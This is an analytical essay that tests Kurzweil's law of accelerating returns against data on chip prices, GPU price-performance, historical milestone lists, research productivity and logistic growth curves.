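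Tuomi's evidence on prices matters more for Kurzweil. Economists adjust computer prices for quality, so a better machine at the same price counts as a price cut. By the early 1990s, their studies mostly showed declines of 20 to 30 percent a year. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Tuomi gives 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30 percent a year. The correct halving times are still longer than 18 months, and longer than the doubling time of Kurzweil's curve, which is about 17 months in 1985.

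The later figures fit Kurzweil's claim better. In one study that Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. The time it took prices to halve shrank from 42 months to 20 and then to 16, which is the kind of acceleration Kurzweil described. But Tuomi notes that another method gives a decline of only about 17 percent a year for the late 1990s, and that memory prices fell more slowly in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

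According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003), Kurzweil and Tuomi were to debate the matter at the Accelerating Change '03 conference. Kurzweil also published a written response, and Tuomi answered it. Kurzweil had already defended against much of the criticism in his 2001 essay. He argued that transistor counts are the wrong measure because they leave out gains from faster circuits and better designs, and that the right measure is computing speed per unit of cost. A price index for whole computers also covers disks and screens, so it could easily fall more slowly than the cost of a calculation.

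This defence answers the attack on Moore's law, but Kurzweil's dates still depend on the doubling time being right. In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling noted that a three-year doubling time would matter for Kurzweil's long-range forecasts. That figure was plausible, since the chip industry's 2001 roadmap used it for near-term transistor counts. If price-performance had doubled every three years from 2000, $1,000 would buy a human brain's worth of computing in about 2069.

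### Clock speeds stop rising

In 1975, Moore noticed that the growth in chip complexity came from three sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 since 1959, finer components a factor of 32, and "circuit and device cleverness" the remaining factor of 100. He thought the cleverness was nearly used up, so he lengthened his predicted doubling time to two years. Something similar happened to computing speed thirty years later.

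Kurzweil's yearly doubling of computing power had two sources. He wrote in 2001 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 24 months, and that the circuits also became twice as fast in that time because the electrons had less distance to travel. Together these quadruple computing power in two years, which is the same as doubling it every year. Circuit speeds stopped doubling at that rate around 2005.

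The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. For decades, engineers who made a transistor 30 percent narrower could also cut its capacitance and voltage by 30 percent and run it about 40 percent faster. It then used half the power and took up half the area, so the chip got no hotter. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

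By the early 2000s chipmakers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area. The heat per square millimetre then doubles with each generation, and no affordable cooling can keep up.

Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put two or more processors, called cores, on one chip. After Intel launched a dual-core Pentium in spring 2005, journalists again wrote that Moore's Law was finished. In *Less Is Moore*, the columnist Dick Pountain (2005) called such predictions a rite of passage for technology journalists and admitted making one himself in 1997.

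Those stories confused clock speeds with transistor counts, which went on rising for years after clock speeds stalled. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later declared in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore's law was over too, after "a solid fifty year run", but he expected its end to create opportunities for new kinds of computer.

A second core doesn't help unless a program can divide its work. Graphics work divides very well because a chip can calculate thousands of pixels at the same time, and graphics processors (GPUs) were built to do this. Neural networks suit the same chips because most of their work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Chip designers have since added circuits that do only this, and have saved space and power by storing each number in fewer bits.

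### The 2001 formula against today's chips

Kurzweil's formula can be checked against this hardware. It gives the computing power that $1,000 buys as about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026, when its doubling time has fallen to ten and a half months.

The research group Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. This is about the rate expected if transistor counts kept doubling every two years while clock speeds stayed constant. In a later analysis of AI chips, Epoch AI put the growth at 49 percent a year (with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent), which is a doubling time of about 21 months. Even growth of 66 percent a year gives a doubling time of 16 months, well above Kurzweil's.

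The table compares these trends with the growth on Kurzweil's curve over the same years. The first two rows are based on the assumption that each trend held for the full fifteen years.

| Hardware | Period | Actual growth in price-performance | Growth on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 2006–2021 | about 70-fold | about 26,000-fold |
| Machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | about 150-fold | about 26,000-fold |
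| Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 | 2016–2025 | about 37-fold | about 770-fold |

The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did but has about 200 times the performance. Almost all the improvement therefore came from more powerful chips, and none came from lower prices.

The number format affects all such comparisons. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch's data for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. Using one format keeps the measurement consistent over time, but it misses much of the recent progress because AI developers mostly use faster, less precise formats. Our World in Data also notes that the performance figures are theoretical peaks and that the prices are purchase prices in 2024 dollars, excluding electricity and cooling.

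Kurzweil anticipated part of this. He wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assume neural-net calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and he estimated that this assumption was equivalent to about six years of progress. The formula has no jump at 2000, so it is unclear how he applied the factor. A test of his forecast should use it unchanged for chips built for neural networks and divide it by 100 for ordinary processors.

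The highest value that Epoch lists is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, for Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip released in 2024. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's curve gives 2.3 × 10^16 for that year, about 50 times as much. He doesn't say which year's dollars he used. If he used dollars from about 2000, his $1,000 is worth nearly $2,000 after inflation, and the gap narrows to a little under 30 times.

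On that more generous reading, the chip reached in 2024 a level that Kurzweil had forecast for 2019. A five-year error is respectable for a forecast made in 2001, and a plain exponential would have been much further off. At the twentieth century's average pace, $1,000 would have bought about 7 × 10^12 calculations per second in 2024, less than a hundredth of what the TPU delivers. But the delay is growing, because hardware is improving more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. If it keeps improving at Epoch's rate of 49 percent a year, it will reach his threshold of one human brain for $1,000 around 2032, nine years after his date.

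This comparison also somewhat overstates the hardware's progress. Kurzweil plotted whole computers, while this comparison counts only the chip and leaves out the machine it needs around it. Most buyers also get less for their money than the best chip offers, since most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high. Part of the gain since 2006 cannot be repeated, because it came from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8. That halved their length twice, and only three more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit.

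## Dating the milestones of history

Kurzweil extends his law from computing, a single technology with a century of data, to everything since the first living cells. For this wider claim he relies on "Countdown to Singularity", the chart that Kelly attacked, from the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. It shows some twenty major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with shrinking gaps between them. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, while 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

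### Two ways for gaps to shrink

The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. An event 10,000 years ago that was followed by another 5,000 years later appears at 10,000 on the horizontal axis and 5,000 on the vertical axis. Kurzweil's events fall roughly on a straight line, along which each gap is a fixed fraction of the time between the event and the present. If that fraction is one half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and each gap is half the one before.

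Kurzweil claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, so the gaps between them halve every ten calendar years. If the gap started at ten years, it would shrink to less than four days after a century, by which time about 1,500 milestones would have passed, a fantastic but finite number. This sounds like a series in which each gap is half the one before, but in that series infinitely many milestones fit into 20 years, like the doublings on a hyperbola. Bess followed a series of this second kind when he calculated that a doubling would take about eight hours by the fifteenth cycle, some 27 years ahead.

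The line on the chart implies an asymptote that is absent from the forecast in the text. Drum extended the line in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), and it implied that major inventions should already be arriving a week apart.

In an email to Drum, Kurzweil rightly said that the line should not be extended, because a logarithmic axis of past time cannot run into the future. The axis gives the same width to the step from ten years ago to one year ago as to the step from one year ago to five weeks ago, so the present lies infinitely far to the right. But if the chart only shows that events sped up in the past, as he also wrote, then nobody can use it to predict when the singularity will come. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, recommends plotting the rate of events instead of the time between them, which makes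 it easy to see any date at which the rate becomes infinite.

### Modis's twenty-eight milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, collected much of the data that Kurzweil used in later versions of the chart, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. His original study dates from 2002, and he explains the method again in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), first published in 2022.

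He gathered 302 events from timelines in thirteen sources, then looked for clusters among the events and reduced them to 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. To turn dates into a measure of complexity, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

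Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve to these values. The bell-shaped curve describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. Each fit gives dates for the milestones after the Internet.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis plotted complexity against each milestone's number in the list, not its date. On his exponential, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so each gap is a little less than half the one before. The gaps in the exponential column therefore form a converging series. In 2012, Modis calculated that on this curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022 and change would become infinite less than a year later.

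Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of the 2002 study, that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 (his tables elsewhere put the first in 2009), and that he had seen none of them. He took this as support for the logistic curve, which puts the next milestone around 2033. He suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might qualify as a milestone. One of his sources, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had offered two undated future milestones, in which humans first devastate the environment and then disappear.

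The missing milestones count against an asymptote around 2022, which Kurzweil never predicted. But Modis's list also fits poorly with Kurzweil's actual claim. Its last two gaps are 50 years (from modern physics and electricity to nuclear energy and the transistor) and 45 years (from there to the Internet). If the rate of milestones doubled every decade, the gap after a 50-year one would be about ten years. The converging series also fails within the list itself. The three gaps from the Renaissance to 1950 are 316, 123 and 50 years, each about 40 percent of the one before, so the next should have been about 20 years rather than 45.

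Kurzweil could answer that his own list counts the computer and the personal computer as separate events, which would shorten the recent gaps. That is true, but it means the result depends on which events one counts.

### The arrival of AI

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press. It came ten years before the date his logistic curve predicted and fourteen years after the date his exponential curve predicted, so it gives little support to either.

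For the new study, Modis dropped everything before the domestication of fire and compiled 128 entries, which he grouped into 14 milestones. Three sets of entries came from the 2002 study. ChatGPT supplied another 25 entries, which he says he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, but only a few eminent scientists, including two laureates, suggested additions, one or two each. In the new logistic fit, the next milestone falls in 2050–2052 and complexity starts to decline after AI.

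The gap from the Internet to AI is only 28 years, though, after gaps of 50 and 45 years. By Modis's own measure, the Internet therefore added more complexity than any earlier milestone, and change was still accelerating. The earlier fit put the peak of the bell curve in the mid-1990s. The new one puts it about three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2016 by interpolation. Modis concluded both times that humanity is at the top of the curve, so Kelly's complaint that the singularity is always near seems to apply to Modis's peak as well.

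### Choosing the events

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the problem of selection before Modis published on it. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking events that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier showed how easy this is. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and then a run of failed Mars missions to "prove" that space exploration is winding down. An optimist in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed, and predicted a moral singularity in about 1969.

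The biologist P. Z. Myers made a similar point about the older half of the chart on his blog, Pharyngula. Several of Kurzweil's milestones in that half are ranks of human classification: mammals, primates, the superfamily of apes, the family of great apes, the genus *Homo*, and *Homo sapiens*. Myers objected that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so a chart for cows would match the human one for the first few billion years. Because each rank has to be younger than the one that contains it, tracing any living species down through its ranks gives a series of events that closes in on the present, whether or not evolution has sped up.

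In a 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil wrote that his exponential trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 offered better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a fair defence of the computing charts, since a machine's speed and price are matters of fact, but it does not help with the milestones, because no measurement can settle whether the Cambrian explosion and the telephone deserve equal weight.

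Kurzweil argues in his 2005 book that the trend does not depend on his own choice of milestones. He plotted fifteen lists together, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got a thicker line with the same slope. He then showed Modis's 28 milestones, which he said removed the noise and revealed the same progression.

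The lists are less independent than this suggests. Two of the fifteen are labelled "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003". Modis admitted that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from weak sources, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

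Averaging a dozen lists, even truly independent ones, would remove the quirks of individual authors but not a bias that they all share, and all of them looked back from roughly the same time. Modis wrote that people remember fewer important events the further back they look, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". A friend had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, but he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it, or even of the Internet, in a thousand years.

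Combining the lists makes the problem worse. Of Modis's sources, only Sagan's gave dates for the whole period, and most came from specialists who covered part of it. Suppose a geologist names 25 events from four billion years and a historian names 25 from the last five thousand. The combined list shows a huge acceleration where the historian's events begin, even if each of them stopped at 25 only because it was a convenient number.

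Modis's final list is suspiciously regular in this way. Each of the eight factors of ten between ten billion and a hundred years ago contains two, three or four of his milestones. Any list spread this evenly over a logarithmic scale gives a nearly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. His clustering method encourages such a spread, because he sorted events into time bins that get wider the further back they go. Two turning points a million years apart in the distant past fall into the same bin and become one milestone, while turning points only a few decades apart in recent centuries are counted separately.

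In the 2025 paper, Modis accepts that there is "some truth" in the worry about memory but gives two reasons to discount it. His list includes only the most important events, which are unlikely to be forgotten. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one. The second reason is a good answer to the worry about forgetting, but it means that a forecast for the next several centuries rests on about half a dozen dates. It also doesn't address the opposite error of counting recent events as milestones too soon.

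Even so, technology clearly changed more between 1900 and 2000 than in most earlier millennia, and cultural change is much faster than biological evolution. But the charts do not reliably measure how fast change has accelerated, which is what a forecaster needs to know. A better test would compare lists of milestones compiled in different centuries. If scholars in 1700 and 1900 also found that the gaps between milestones shrank toward their own time, that would show that much of the pattern comes from the observer.

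### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, used a much longer list and found a slowdown. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate rose until 1873 and has fallen since. By the early 2000s it was about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. He also found that American patents per head of the US population peaked in 1915.

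Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to a list of twenty events that he chose himself. Huebner's count has other problems, such as giving a minor improvement the same weight as the steam engine. Historians may also need decades to recognise which recent inventions mattered, so his list could miss recent events for the same reason that shorter lists exaggerate them. Limited space also restricts how many events a reference book can include, however much people invent.

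Dividing by world population matters even more. The rate was seven innovations per billion people a year in both 1600 and 2005, but the population grew from about 550 million to 6.5 billion, so the total rose from about four innovations a year to about 45. Kurzweil's law is about the total, so a falling rate per head does not contradict it. But an elevenfold rise in four centuries means one doubling about every 115 years, and Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles every ten years.

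## The rising cost of new ideas

The decline Huebner found in innovations per person does not contradict Kurzweil's total, but it raises the question of how much work that total requires. If each advance takes more work than the one before, progress can keep its pace only while more and more people work on it.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves used this idea against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), published in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough for human-level AI, because someone also has to write the software. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they considered three ways to produce that software: understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely to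 succeed by 2045.

Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. A computer chip repeats a few kinds of part billions of times, whereas evolution and experience have shaped each circuit in the brain separately, so neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, and some of them force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

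In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling thought the same was true of cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. A good theory can keep complexity from slowing progress for a while, because it replaces many separate facts with a few laws.

Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written to answer such criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. He argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, so most of the brain's circuits must repeat a much smaller number of patterns. As evidence of progress in software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million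 times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors explained a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms explained the remaining factor of 43,000.

The genome limits how much information the brain's inborn design can contain, but a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The planning problem is better evidence, but it is only one example, and Kurzweil's figures leave out how much research the gain required.

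Events since 2011 have contradicted Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers without that understanding built the AI systems of the 2020s, which write essays, program computers and solve hard mathematical problems. The brake may still be real, since those developers also spent far more every year. AI Impacts objected that the argument was only qualitative, and that without a measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing, nobody could tell whether progress would be too slow to meet a particular date. Economists do have a way to measure this kind of brake.

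### What steady growth requires

The standard equation of research economics is

dA/dt = a S^m A^f

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (the number of researchers, for example) and a is a constant. The exponent m determines how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If m is below 1, they make less than twice as much, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

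The exponent f corresponds to p in the feedback model, and the two equations are the same when S is constant. Past ideas help new ones when f is positive and hinder them when f is negative.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = a S^m A^(f − 1)

If f is below 1, the last factor shrinks as technology improves. Growth can stay steady only if effort rises just fast enough to make up for this. When effort grows at rate n, S^m grows at rate mn, while A^(f − 1) shrinks at rate (1 − f)g. The two cancel out when mn = (1 − f)g, so the long-run growth rate is

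g = mn / (1 − f)

Technology that grows faster than this slows down, because the drag outweighs the extra effort, and technology that grows more slowly speeds up.

Steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort. With m = 1, the growth rate is the same as in the feedback model with growing budgets. If effort stops growing (n = 0), technology never stops improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

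Kurzweil assumed that f = 1, as do many economists' models of growth, and at that value a constant number of researchers is enough.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. This counts equipment as well as people, and it gives less able researchers less weight as long as they earn less. If f were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

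| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
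| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is steady growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The familiar straight-line chart of transistor counts doesn't show this increase in effort.

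Kurzweil's mechanism was operating throughout this period. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers for designing chips than engineers in 1971. The measured productivity already includes any help those computers gave, so the industry needed 18 times the effort even with that help.

The farm results depend on which research one counts. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, but total corn research rose only about 5-fold when Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection. By that broader measure, cotton was the one clear exception to the general decline in research productivity.

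For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures absolute gains, such as new drugs or years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so progress in a field can also get easier for a time.

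Kurzweil could reply that any single technology eventually reaches its limits and that progress comes from replacing it. The figures for the whole economy address this objection because they include every new industry since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues measured growth as the rise in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. By that measure, research productivity halved about every 13 years, even though new paradigms emerged throughout the period.

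They also cite evidence of something like the complexity brake. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, as one would expect if newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

### Doubts about the measurements

The measure of effort is the easiest part to criticize. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for Moore's law fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which firms and which spending they included. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the early data may omit other firms, which would make the rise in effort look larger than it was.

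José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, suspected that Intel's heavy spending might explain the result, so he redid the calculation for the suppliers of chipmaking equipment and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold when adjusted for wages. Adjusting for inflation instead gave almost the same answer. He concluded that no plausible choice of firms would make research productivity constant.

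The medical figures are less reliable. Academics may publish more papers without doing more research, and Bloom and colleagues used publications to measure effort. For all cancers together, research productivity fell 4.8-fold when they counted clinical trials but only 1.2-fold when they counted all publications.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It questions why the next doubling should take as few people as the first, when 25 doublings had already made chips more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. In absolute terms, chip research has become far more productive. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, each unit of research effort added about 160,000 times as many transistors a year at the end of that period as at the beginning.

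Bloom and colleagues largely accept this objection. They write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for Kurzweil's law, because the law is a claim about exponential growth. The objection also does not apply to their results for medicine, where they measured absolute gains.

Ideas can help later research and still become "harder to find". With m = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − f at 0.2 for Moore's law, so f is 0.8. Past progress helped chip researchers a great deal, but not quite enough to sustain exponential growth without more researchers. For the whole economy, 1 − f is 3.4, so f is −2.4.

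These estimates depend on how progress is measured and on the value assumed for m. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness has grown by 17.5 percent a year instead of 35, and f is 0.6. Steady trends determine only the ratio of m to 1 − f. If researchers duplicate so much work that m is 0.5, then f for transistor counts is 0.9.

Economists also disagree about what the economy-wide decline means. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and colleagues (2025) examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Using 46 years of data on American firms, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patenting. This weakens the argument that slow economic growth means ideas are scarce, although firms also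 patent for legal and strategic reasons. The finding does not affect the result for transistors.

Ricón knows of no good reason why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of its tools, and none of these data provide one. The particle accelerators at CERN are far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but their builders also had computers and better materials. Scott Alexander, whom Ricón quotes, thinks we should by default expect science to make constant progress from exponentially growing inputs. If he is right, the decline is not a sign that science has recently gone wrong, but inputs must still grow exponentially to keep progress constant.

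### Disruptive papers and missing references

Citations seemed to provide separate evidence that science was slowing down. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. A paper scores +1 if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, which suggests it displaced that work. It scores −1 if they always cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

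In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues traced the decline to a fault in the data. If the database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its references, so it automatically scores +1 once anyone cites it. Such entries make up a larger share of the older records. Holst and colleagues checked the original papers and found that most did have references, which the database had missed. A plotting mistake also left these entries out of the 2023 paper's charts of scores, although its averages included them.

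Funk, Park and Leahey replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains without those entries. Even if they are right, the original figure of more than 90 percent is a poor estimate of the decline. The score also measures how authors cite, which can change for many reasons, and doesn't measure how much research effort an advance takes. The evidence on research effort is much more useful for judging whether exponential growth can last.

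### When effort stops growing

Suppose that f is 0.8, as estimated for transistor counts with m = 1, and that chip research stops growing. Transistor counts at first double every two years. After about 14 years, growth has slowed to half its original rate, or a doubling every four years. After 40 years, counts have risen a little under 800-fold, compared with a millionfold under the old trend. This slowdown happens without reaching a physical limit, and someone who had looked only at the chart of transistor counts would have had no warning of it.

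Research effort cannot grow faster than the workforce forever. In the United States, it has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. If that continued while the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, the share of the workforce doing research would double every 21 years. A share that started at 5 percent would reach 100 percent in about 90 years.

Long before then, research effort would have to slow to something closer to the growth rate of the workforce. If effort grew by 1 percent a year, the same estimates imply that transistor counts would grow by 5 percent a year in the long run, and the technology of the whole economy by 0.3 percent. Faster growth would then require research effort from something other than people, possibly AI.

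## How growth levels off and why ceilings are hard to foresee

When ideas get harder to find, growth slows but need not stop. On an S-curve it does stop, because something it depends on runs out, such as people who have not yet caught a disease. Data from the early part of the curve contain almost no information about the ceiling, even though the equation is simple and quick to fit.

### Growth that uses up its room

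In logistic growth, speed is proportional both to what the process has achieved and to what remains:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the level reached so far, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. In an epidemic, the factor y reflects the fact that more sick people cause more new infections. But each new infection also needs someone who is still healthy, and the term in brackets is the share of such people left. When y is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero. The product of the two is largest when y is half of L, so the inflection point lies at half the ceiling.

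To solve the equation, one moves everything containing y to the left and integrates both sides, which gives

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t0)

where t0 is the date of the inflection point. The ratio of growth achieved to growth remaining therefore rises exponentially from beginning to end. It is 1 to 9 when the process has reached a tenth of its ceiling and 9 to 1 when it has reached nine tenths, an 81-fold change. If the quantity at first doubles every year, that whole passage takes 6.3 years. Solving for y gives the usual form of the curve:

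y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Long before t0, this is almost the same as the exponential E = L e^(k(t − t0)), the path the quantity would have followed without a ceiling. The two are related by

y = E / (1 + E/L)

With a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve is at 91 when the exponential reaches 100. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the S-curve is at 500 and the exponential is at 1,000, still only a factor of two apart.

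### Modis's fourteenfold limit

Modis built his 2012 argument against the singularity on this comparison. He holds that every real exponential is the beginning of an S-curve, and he wanted to know how much growth remains once a trend starts to look explosive. He tabulated how far the exponential runs ahead of the S-curve at each stage:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds the S-curve by |
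|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

Modis thinks nobody could overlook a 15 percent gap between a trend and an exponential curve. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold rise ahead of it.

Modis also wanted an upper limit on the remaining growth. He argued that a process below about a tenth of its final size cannot affect society seriously, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height is still vulnerable to rabbits. *There Will Be No Singularity*, which gives a short version of the argument, puts the remaining growth at 7 to 10 times. The 2012 chapter raises this to 14 times, because US oil production had reached only about 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had already replaced nearly all the horses. His other two examples were world population,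 at 8 percent, and transistors per chip, at about 12 percent. He concluded that growth of this size in any trend that might lead to a singularity would not be alarming.

The sevenfold figure follows from the table, but it is a minimum. A trend with no visible bend could be at 13 percent of its ceiling or at a millionth of it. Only the fourteenfold figure sets an upper limit on growth, and it is based on a seedling and three examples. One of the three is close to circular, because Modis took the ceiling for transistors from Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which would mean at most three more doublings.

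A trend can also matter before it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. A disease that has killed a million people is serious whether it goes on to kill two million or five hundred million.

Computing easily breaks the rule. The IBM PC of 1981 used a processor with 29,000 transistors, and few people would deny that personal computers seriously affected society in the following years. Fourteen times 29,000 is about 400,000, but Intel's 80486 had 1.2 million transistors in 1989. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil made the broader point that computing had already improved trillions-fold since it began, and several billion-fold since he was an undergraduate.

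Modis could answer that each of those improvements came from a separate S-curve with its own limit, but those limits would not cap the total. His case would then rest on the claim that slow periods separate one curve from the next. He expected a lull of about twenty years for microchips, roughly as long as the fast growth before it.

Kurzweil also objected, correctly, that car accidents, AIDS and GDP, which Modis used as examples, are not information technologies and have nothing to do with his law. He added that the price-performance of computing had "not shown any slow down", which was already doubtful in 2012, since GPUs had been improving much more slowly than his curve.

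### What early data leave out

Two S-curves that start along the same exponential can have very different ceilings and still look alike for a long time.

| Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 250 | 200 | 244 |
| 500 | 333 | 476 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |

When the exponential reaches 100, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the level by 9 percent. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect that difference.

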